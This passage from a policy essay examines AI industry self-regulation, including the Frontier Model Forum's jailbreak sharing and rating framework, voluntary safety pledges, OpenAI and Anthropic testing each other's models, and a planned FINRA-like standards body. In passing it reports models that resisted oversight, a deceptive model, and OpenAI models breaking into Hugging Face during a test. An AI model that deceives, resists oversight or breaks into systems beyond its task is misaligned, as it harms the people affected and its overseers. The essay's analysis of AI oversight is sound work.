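Member companies are likely to share a lot about jailbreaks and much less about dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and passing it on does the finder almost no harm. Sharing it may even spare the finder the political trouble that follows a rival's accident. But a company that reports a new dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has advanced. The three examples in the February update fit this pattern, since none is a capability, but they are too few to prove it. The pattern would be a problem for coordinated pausing, which depends on developers reporting dangerous capabilities promptly.

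Outsiders cannot check how many warnings the members have exchanged, who sent them, how long the senders waited, or whether a warning ever led a company to change or delay a model. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help criminals. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish the number of warnings exchanged each year, the typical delay between finding a flaw and sharing it, and the proportion of warnings that led to a fix.

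In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event. It argues that sharing information should not inadvertently create a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This argument is reasonable for near misses, which a company might never mention if each one brought an official inquiry. It is much weaker for serious incidents, where rivals could hear of a danger before the public authority that has to deal with it. A company that must report an incident under California's SB 53 has to do so whether or not it has told the Forum.

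The channel is also limited to members. Hugging Face had no access to it when OpenAI's models broke in. The Forum had said in February that it would try sharing with non-member companies, but planned to start with other frontier AI developers.

### Standards and grants

The Forum also writes guidance, and its *Publications* lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. A May 2025 brief on biological risks comes closest to a shared threshold. It describes a growing consensus about the capability level at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, but each member still decides whether its own model has reached that level.

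In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which proposes a common way to score jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Assessors consider how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the method to CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

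If they do, two companies could compare the failures of their safeguards. The rating would help a security team decide what to fix first, but it would not oblige anyone to hold back a model with a badly rated flaw. So the Forum can share information and has begun to write standards, which are the first two of the five powers described at the start. It does not inspect its members, punish them or decide anything for them, and the companies still do all four jobs in a release decision themselves.

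The safeguards of Frontier Model Forum members also differ a good deal in strength. The research group FAR.AI tested four developers' models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while those of Google, a founding member, and xAI, a non-member, failed.

The Forum's most visible contribution is money for research. Its four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025, an average of about $400,000 per grant across both rounds. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, over 100 proposals competed in the second round, and the winners included Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI.

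The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. SecureBio wrote it to find out whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work that usually needs an expert. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so it also benefits companies outside the Forum. The fund has also paid Apollo and SecureBio, which now assess developers from the inside. Apollo works in OpenAI's pilot, and SecureBio works with Anthropic.

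The arrangement has become less independent, though. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund directly, so an association run by AI developers chooses which researchers receive money to study the dangers of AI. FAR.AI published an unflattering result about a founding member despite its grant, but a group hoping for another grant may be more careful about what it publishes.

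### Promises to the White House

The most systematic evidence on voluntary promises concerns a pledge to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed it in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what their models can do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They used the pledge's wording to divide its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company got a point for each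 question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, supported a yes; leaks and press reports did not count.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, compared with about half if they had guessed at random, so the pledge's vague wording left a lot of room for judgement.

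The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%, but half of them do not make models that produce such material and passed almost automatically. The eight that do still averaged 84%, more than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and six of the eight sit on the coalition's steering committee. This is the study's best evidence in favour of industry bodies, because a group of companies agreed on a precise technical standard and most of the companies that needed it appear to use it. However, labelling an image is a much smaller burden for a developer than delaying a model.

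Model weights were the weakest area. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was 17%, though the paper also gives it as 22.9%. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Because the scores measure what companies are willing to document, they are a good guide to whether the public can hold a company to its promise, but much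 less so to how safe its models are.

Wang and colleagues fault the pledge itself because nobody created a way to monitor it. They recommend that future commitments be precise, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and let the public verify the results.

### Why Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, against 41% for the ten other companies. The companies also differed in other ways, so this gap is not enough to conclude that the Forum improves its members' conduct.

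| Companies | In the Forum? | Signed the pledge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | July 2023 | 74.4% |
| Inflection | No | July 2023 | 36.7% |
| Eight others, including Nvidia and Cohere | No | September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple | No | July 2024 | 13.3% |

Every Forum member was among the first to sign. Inflection was the only early signatory outside the Forum, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in the spring of 2024, so its record offers little evidence of what a healthy company would have done outside the Forum. With these data, we cannot separate the effect of membership from whatever made six large companies sign early.

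The scoring also slightly favours members. Seven companies got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. That question is one of 30, so it is worth 3.3 percentage points and accounts for about a tenth of the gap of nearly 34 points.

The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules explain more of its members' safety performance than its activities do. The Forum accepts only companies that already have a safety record, and it confirmed that Amazon and Meta had to demonstrate theirs. Its members would therefore tend to perform well even if joining changed nothing. They are also rich companies that build the kind of model the pledge was written for, whereas some of the commitments hardly apply to a business such as Palantir or Salesforce.

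The dates are a further reason for doubt, because most of the Forum's work came too late to affect these scores. When the scoring period ended in December 2024, the Forum had published eight briefs, six of them in the previous five months. It had not yet signed its information-sharing agreement or published any of its five technical reports.

To estimate a body's effect, a researcher would need scores from before and after companies joined:

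effect = (members' improvement) − (other companies' improvement)

In an invented example, members' scores rise from 60% to 74% after joining, while non-members' scores rise from 35% to 41% over the same period. Members improve by 14 points and non-members by 6, which suggests an effect of 8 points. Comparing only the final scores would show a gap of 33 points and give the body about four times as much credit. Even the 8-point estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the body.

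This comparison is impossible for the four founders, because they signed the White House pledge and launched the Forum in the same month. It might have been possible for Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later, if someone had scored them in early 2024. Defenders of the Forum therefore should not rely on the study's correlation, but the study doesn't show that the Forum has failed either.

### The Seoul commitments

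The promises companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul are easier to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that later signatories brought the total to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that made the pledge had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The pledge did not prompt all twelve. An earlier edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before the summit. Of the other seventeen companies, nine published policies afterward.

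The pledge probably influenced some of the nine, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the month of the Paris summit. This timing is better evidence of cause than the high scores of Forum members. The pledge had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. A company that missed it was almost certain to be detected and risked public embarrassment, although the penalty was small.

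Eight companies that signed the voluntary pledge appear not to have fully met it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a voluntary pact could bring in the outsiders that American developers worry about most.

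Publishing a framework is also much easier than keeping the signatories' most demanding promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic has since weakened its promise.

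*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods.

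In the same study, a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. This is encouraging for advocates of an industry body, because the body could combine those practices into a single standard, and at least one company has already agreed to each of them. The Forum has published several briefs on what a framework should contain, but it has not required its members to adopt one another's best practices.

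In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California has since required the largest developers to publish a framework. The commitments may have made that law easier to pass, because most of those companies had already written the document it required. If so, they helped bring about regulation, whereas critics usually fear that voluntary promises will hinder it.

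### Two rivals test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that competitors can test each other's models without a separate body to organise it. In June and early July, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They switched off some of the outer safeguards and published their findings on the same day in August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations, looking for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with harmful projects and resisting oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with plans such as making drugs or weapons more readily than Anthropic's own models did. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override those instructions, but were weaker than o3 at resisting some jailbreaks. On one set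 of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic concluded that o3 was, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, though a sceptic might expect a company to judge a competitor's products harshly. The public also learned more about specific weaknesses in individual models from the exercise than from the Forum's reports on its first year of information sharing, although both companies were Forum members throughout.

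The bilateral test between Anthropic and OpenAI is good evidence for the view that companies can cooperate on safety without handing decisions to a consortium. Such a test needs no common budget, voting rules or agreement among six boards, but it can end whenever either company withdraws. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests, but that access depended on its own decision.

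The tests also came too late to prevent a release, because all the models were already on sale. OpenAI had even launched the newer GPT-5 before the results came out. The two companies used different tests, too. An industry body could fix both problems by requiring the same tests on every member's models before release. But it would need the power to inspect, which none of the Forum's members has given it.

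### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, an older organisation, tried to influence AI companies by including their critics. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. Unlike the Forum, it admitted universities, charities and human rights groups as members, and gave people from outside the industry as many board seats as the companies. It has published guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the release of powerful models, and helped launch a public database of AI incidents.

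Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in an open letter that civil society's role there was shrinking. It had hoped to influence companies' behavior, but had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban uses of facial recognition that it considered incompatible with human rights, a position the Partnership did not share.

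The letter is one former member's account. Other charities stayed, and Access Now might have been less disappointed if the Partnership had backed its campaign. But unlike the public, Access Now could see whether companies responded to criticism inside the organisation. Its complaint also suggests that outside directors are not enough to prevent capture. The Partnership had them from the beginning, but its guidance was voluntary, so a company could hear criticism and still do what it had already planned.

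An industry body with binding rules could make better use of such people because their votes would affect what a company was allowed to do, which also gives companies a reason to keep them out.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest joint statement dates from 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, ran confidential talks afterwards. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the resulting ten principles state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it.

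It is unclear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but adds that nobody knows whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as participants who contributed to the work, and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

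A day-old statement cannot have changed anyone's conduct yet, but the earlier pledges suggest what to expect. The Seoul promise that companies kept most visibly required a particular document by a particular date. "Honest by design" includes nothing comparable that an outsider could look for. A company with lower standards than OpenAI could have released the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra and still endorsed the principle. At the launch, Hassabis called for ten times as much money and talent for safety and security research. If Google DeepMind and the other companies adopted that as a target and published their spending, the public could check whether they had met it.

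The White House has added deadlines to its Accord with six companies. LaCasse reports that the companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027, though it is unknown what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

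## Whether a self-regulator needs law behind it: the planned Standards Authority and FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three founders of the Frontier Model Forum, are planning a stronger industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for testing models and reporting accidents. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Federal law gives FINRA the power to fine brokers and put them out of business. The Standards Authority would have no such law behind it, at least at first.

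### How the plan lost its government half

In an essay on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body with a board of independent technical experts, industry funding and federal oversight. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* notes that it would also use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models.

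Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Hassabis thought most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end".

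Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the proposal, but the developers' leaders disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Altman preferred an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, led by the United States. Only Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body that could start work before it had the power to block releases.

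The government was working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. Claims Journal reports that the plan was meant to satisfy both banks, which were worried about cyberattacks, and AI companies, which had complained that the government's June restrictions on their models were inconsistent. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices being made at the time.

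The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

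Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

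### What the Authority would do

The companies want concrete tests and audits rather than general ethical principles, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). The Authority would have four tasks:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
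- set qualifications for the people and organisations that audit models and developers.

The last two tasks would fill gaps, since many promises in safety frameworks are too vague to check. The White House Accord, which came five days after the plan became public, calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but no one has settled who is qualified. A common definition of a qualified auditor would make it harder for a company to hire the least demanding one it could find.

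The companies have not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some of them. Members of the working group planning the Authority doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests, and some want to supplement its work with further evaluations. CAISI's name may also have changed. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same organisation.

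A shortage of government testers would be a good reason for the industry to pay for more, but not necessarily to choose or manage them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. It adds that, with only about five frontier AI developers to assess, government testing might be faster than building a system of private assessors. A levy on developers could pay for the government testing.

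Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. The Authority would set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and could apply its standards to these developers later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would shut competitors out while giving them no part in writing the rules, which is a sign of regulatory capture. But a voluntary body also has too little power over outside developers, because it can declare that Meta's next model needs an evaluation but cannot make Meta hand over the model.

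The working group has considered several people to run the Authority, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House officials, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. The companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026 and before that was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject unusually well, but Christiano has a formal role at one of the Authority's founders, and METR's staff work inside another. It is unclear who is still under consideration, and the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list.

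Stan reports that nobody has set out what powers the Authority would have over a member that breaks its rules, which is the most important missing detail. By early December the three companies had not announced the Authority's launch, so its membership rules, tests and penalties were still only plans.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA grew out of a voluntary organisation of American investment bankers. In 1933 the bankers drew up a code of fair practice under a New Deal law, and they kept the organisation going after the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1935. The organisation could not bind non-members, so its leaders worked with the SEC on a new law. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let brokers form an association to police its members under the SEC's supervision. The association registered with the SEC in 1939 and merged with the regulatory arm of the New York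 Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let members give one another trading discounts that they refused to everyone else. A broker who depended on these discounts had a strong financial reason to join and to avoid expulsion. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public.

The law restrains FINRA as well as its members. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them, although some minor changes take effect immediately. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules or punish FINRA for failing to enforce them. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use" while industry did most of the policing.

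When FINRA accuses a broker of a violation, the case goes to a hearing panel, which can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The broker can appeal first to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can also bar brokers from the industry for refusing to give investigators documents or testimony. Brokers cannot escape a case by resigning, because FINRA can bring charges for two years after they leave.

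FINRA uses these powers regularly. It supervises about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It imposed nearly $90 million in fines in 2023 and roughly $60 million in 2024. In a typical recent year, it expelled fewer than ten firms and barred a few hundred individuals. Its largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, which was about 6% of the company's revenue for the previous year. In 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood another $26 million for other failings. Even a regulator with full legal authority can evidently set fines that a large member can absorb.

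Legal backing has also not guaranteed that FINRA detects serious violations. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. Neither FINRA nor the SEC discovered the fraud, even though the SEC had received repeated warnings. In the game between developers, legal authority raises *F*, the penalty, but it raises *p*, the chance of detection, only if inspectors use their access well.

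### Alpine Securities and the limits on expulsion

A private body with legal force also faces constitutional limits. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. Courts have since accepted private regulators such as FINRA if a government agency supervises them closely enough.

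Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, tested how closely the SEC must supervise FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled after finding that the firm had charged customers unreasonable fees and misused their money. Alpine's appeal within FINRA delayed the expulsion. FINRA then accused the firm of violating an order to stop the misconduct and began a faster procedure that could have forced Alpine to close before the SEC reviewed the case.

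In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. The majority thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that immediate expulsion gave a private organisation too much unsupervised government power. A broker that closes for months has usually lost its customers for good, so a later victory at the SEC would have done little to help. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion. The court did not stop FINRA's proceedings or decide that FINRA was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

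The *Alpine* ruling would not prevent the Standards Authority from expelling a member under current law, since the Authority would be using only a private club's power over its members, and the expelled developer could still sell its models. If Congress later made the Authority's approval a condition of selling in the United States, a refusal could put a developer out of business, and the reasoning in *Alpine* would become relevant. A court might allow a short delay to one release without prior review, because that is less drastic than expulsion, but an indefinite veto would be harder to defend.

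The law would therefore have to provide a quick government review. If the agency took six months over each disputed case and the Authority's veto could not take effect until then, a developer could release a dangerous model in the meantime. Congress could prevent this by letting a government official impose a temporary block at the Authority's request. The official, rather than a body run by competitors, would then be responsible for the block.

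### The two bodies compared

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary, terms undecided |
| Share information | Members must report complaints and violations, and the public can look up a broker's record | Would write rules for reporting incidents |
| Write standards | Yes, under SEC supervision | Yes, without government supervision |
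| Inspect | Examines members and can demand their records | Would set auditors' qualifications and might test models |
| Punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Nothing announced |
| Decide for members | Seldom | Nothing announced |
| Appeals | FINRA's own council, the SEC, federal courts | Nothing announced |

FINRA mainly punishes misconduct after it happens. It must clear some business in advance, such as underwriters' terms in many public share offerings, but it does not approve each investment a broker sells. Hassabis's plan would eventually go further. SiliconANGLE quotes him as writing that frontier models "would be required to pass" the body's assessment before developers could deploy them in the United States. Despite the label "FINRA for AI", this requirement is closer to how the government approves new medicines than to how FINRA regulates brokers.

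The two industries also differ in size. The SEC has an obvious reason to leave routine work to a private body, since there are thousands of brokers to inspect. With about five developers, the case for doing the same depends on the industry's technical knowledge and money. FINRA can also expel a small brokerage without much effect on its own future, while expelling one founder could remove a third of the Authority's founding members.

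Compulsory membership makes the biggest difference to deterrence. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by releasing a model before the required tests, and leaving the Authority would cost it $1.5 billion in reputation and lost customers. The developer would then have reason to obey only if the Authority caught at least two breaches in three. If membership were a condition of selling in the United States, and expulsion cost the developer $10 billion, catching one in ten would be enough. The law would also make smaller fines effective, because the developer could no longer avoid paying them by resigning.

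However, officials might hesitate to take the developer's models off the market if hospitals and banks depended on them. If the chance of a ban were only one in five, the expected loss after detection would fall to $2 billion, and the body would again have to catch half of all breaches. A range of fines and temporary restrictions that officials are willing to use would probably deter more breaches than a ban that nobody expects them to impose.

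### Ball's licensed private regulators

People who think private regulators need law behind them disagree about whether the law should compel developers or reward them. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a reward. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. Developers could ask the body of their choice to certify that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

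Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion because a customer misused its model. Protection from that liability is worth $50 million a year, so the developer will want certification if it costs $30 million. But if courts seldom hold developers liable for their customers' actions and the chance is only 0.4%, the protection is worth $20 million and the developer stays out. Ball's scheme therefore works best where ordinary liability law is already strong.

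Ball expects competition between private regulators to produce better ways of checking developers at lower cost. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, much as bond issuers could shop for generous credit ratings. Ball recognises this danger, and the government could respond by revoking the licence of a regulator that ignored breaches. But to discover the leniency, the government would need some of the technical expertise that the scheme was supposed to save it from needing.

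The legal protection would also remove one reason for developers to be careful. A certified developer would owe no damages when customers misused its models, so the private regulator's standard would have to replace the threat of damages as the incentive to prevent misuse. But Ball's protection does not cover every accident. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved, so a certified developer would still have been liable for that kind of harm.

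Ball makes a persuasive case for certifying companies instead of individual models. A fixed technical threshold soon covers models no longer at the frontier, and developers update their models too often for each version to be a natural unit of regulation. He points out that many thresholds failed to cover early "reasoning" models because they did not count the later training that gave those models much of their ability. Certifying the company would also cover its internal use of models, its research practices and its security. The Standards Authority could adopt this approach without new law.

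Ball's regulators could be independent organisations with no developers among their members, so his proposal is a stronger argument for private expertise under public supervision than for competitors governing one another.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants the law to compel developers. Stanton quotes his November warning that it takes only "the defection of one company" to endanger the public. He proposes that legislation should have five elements:

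1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. They disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
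3. Every frontier AI developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before its developer could use it to improve future models.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could still license an industry body to test models, if the body could show that its testers were independent of its members. The body could also help define what counts as a serious incident or as employee-like access. Of the four jobs in a release decision, Amodei would let a licensed private organisation gather evidence, while public authorities would set the limits and hold the power to overrule the company's decision and block a release.

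Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has started to follow some of his principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future models, and it has postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps show that a company can apply such limits, but not whether it would accept a much longer wait while its rivals continued. The fourth and fifth principles are mainly meant for that situation.

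The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries about who would control a government regulator. He wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under the White House. His concern has some force after June, when Anthropic lost its two best models to an order it considered excessive. Amodei would require the government to follow a well-defined administrative process before blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. This would help, but a president determined to favour one company could still influence the officials who ran the process.

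Gadinis's objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to a private body like FINRA, because the president appoints the SEC's commissioners and the SEC must approve FINRA's rules. Public supervision protects outsiders from the industry, but it also gives politicians a way to pressure the body. Written reasons, fixed deadlines and appeals to a court would limit that pressure without leaving the companies to supervise themselves.

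### Starting now and adding the law later

Defenders of the Authority can reply that waiting for an ideal law may mean having nothing for years. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but the political scientist Steven Cohen told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Three companies that already agree can write a common rule for reporting incidents without waiting for that vote.

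Hassabis designed his proposal to work in stages, writing that once the assessment had proved "effective and robust, formalisation could quickly follow". Fortune (2026) called the plan politically astute because the administration, which had said it did not want a licensing system, might accept one that began voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly hopes to help develop good practices that could later inform formal standards, without seeking to impose requirements on developers. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered.

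FINRA's history partly supports this reply. The bankers' voluntary organisation lasted only a few years before Congress gave its successor legal authority, and its experience probably helped. But the bankers wanted a law because they had seen that voluntary rules did not bind outsiders, and the crash of 1929 had already persuaded Congress to regulate their industry. Membership did not become compulsory for another 45 years. A similar delay would make the staged approach useless for AI, where Amodei thinks the most dangerous capabilities may be only months away.

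It would also be hard to tell when the assessment had proved itself. Suppose the Authority tests 20 models in its first year, each model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, and the tests miss half of the dangerous ones. The chance that a given model is dangerous and passes is 2.5%. The chance that the whole year goes by without such a mistake is

0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%

A test that misses half of all dangerous models would therefore be more likely than not to go its first year without an accident. The Authority could estimate the miss rate without waiting for an accident by giving its testers some models in which researchers had planted dangerous behaviour, without telling them which ones.

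Someone also has to decide when to make the tests compulsory. If the founders decide, they can keep asking for another year of trials, and a voluntary body that looks successful may persuade Congress that no law is necessary. The Authority could reduce this risk by promising at its launch to publish its test results and refer its standards to Congress by a fixed date. The founders could also commit to supporting a law that gives the government the final say.

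Congress would find it easier to give legal force to a body that already published its proposed rules for comment, gave written reasons and had a majority of outside directors. Horse racing shows the risk of leaving these arrangements until later. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body to write national safety rules for the sport, but a federal appeals court struck down the law in 2022 because the supervising agency could not change those rules. Congress had to amend the law within weeks to give the agency that power.

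## Whether antitrust law lets rivals decide together

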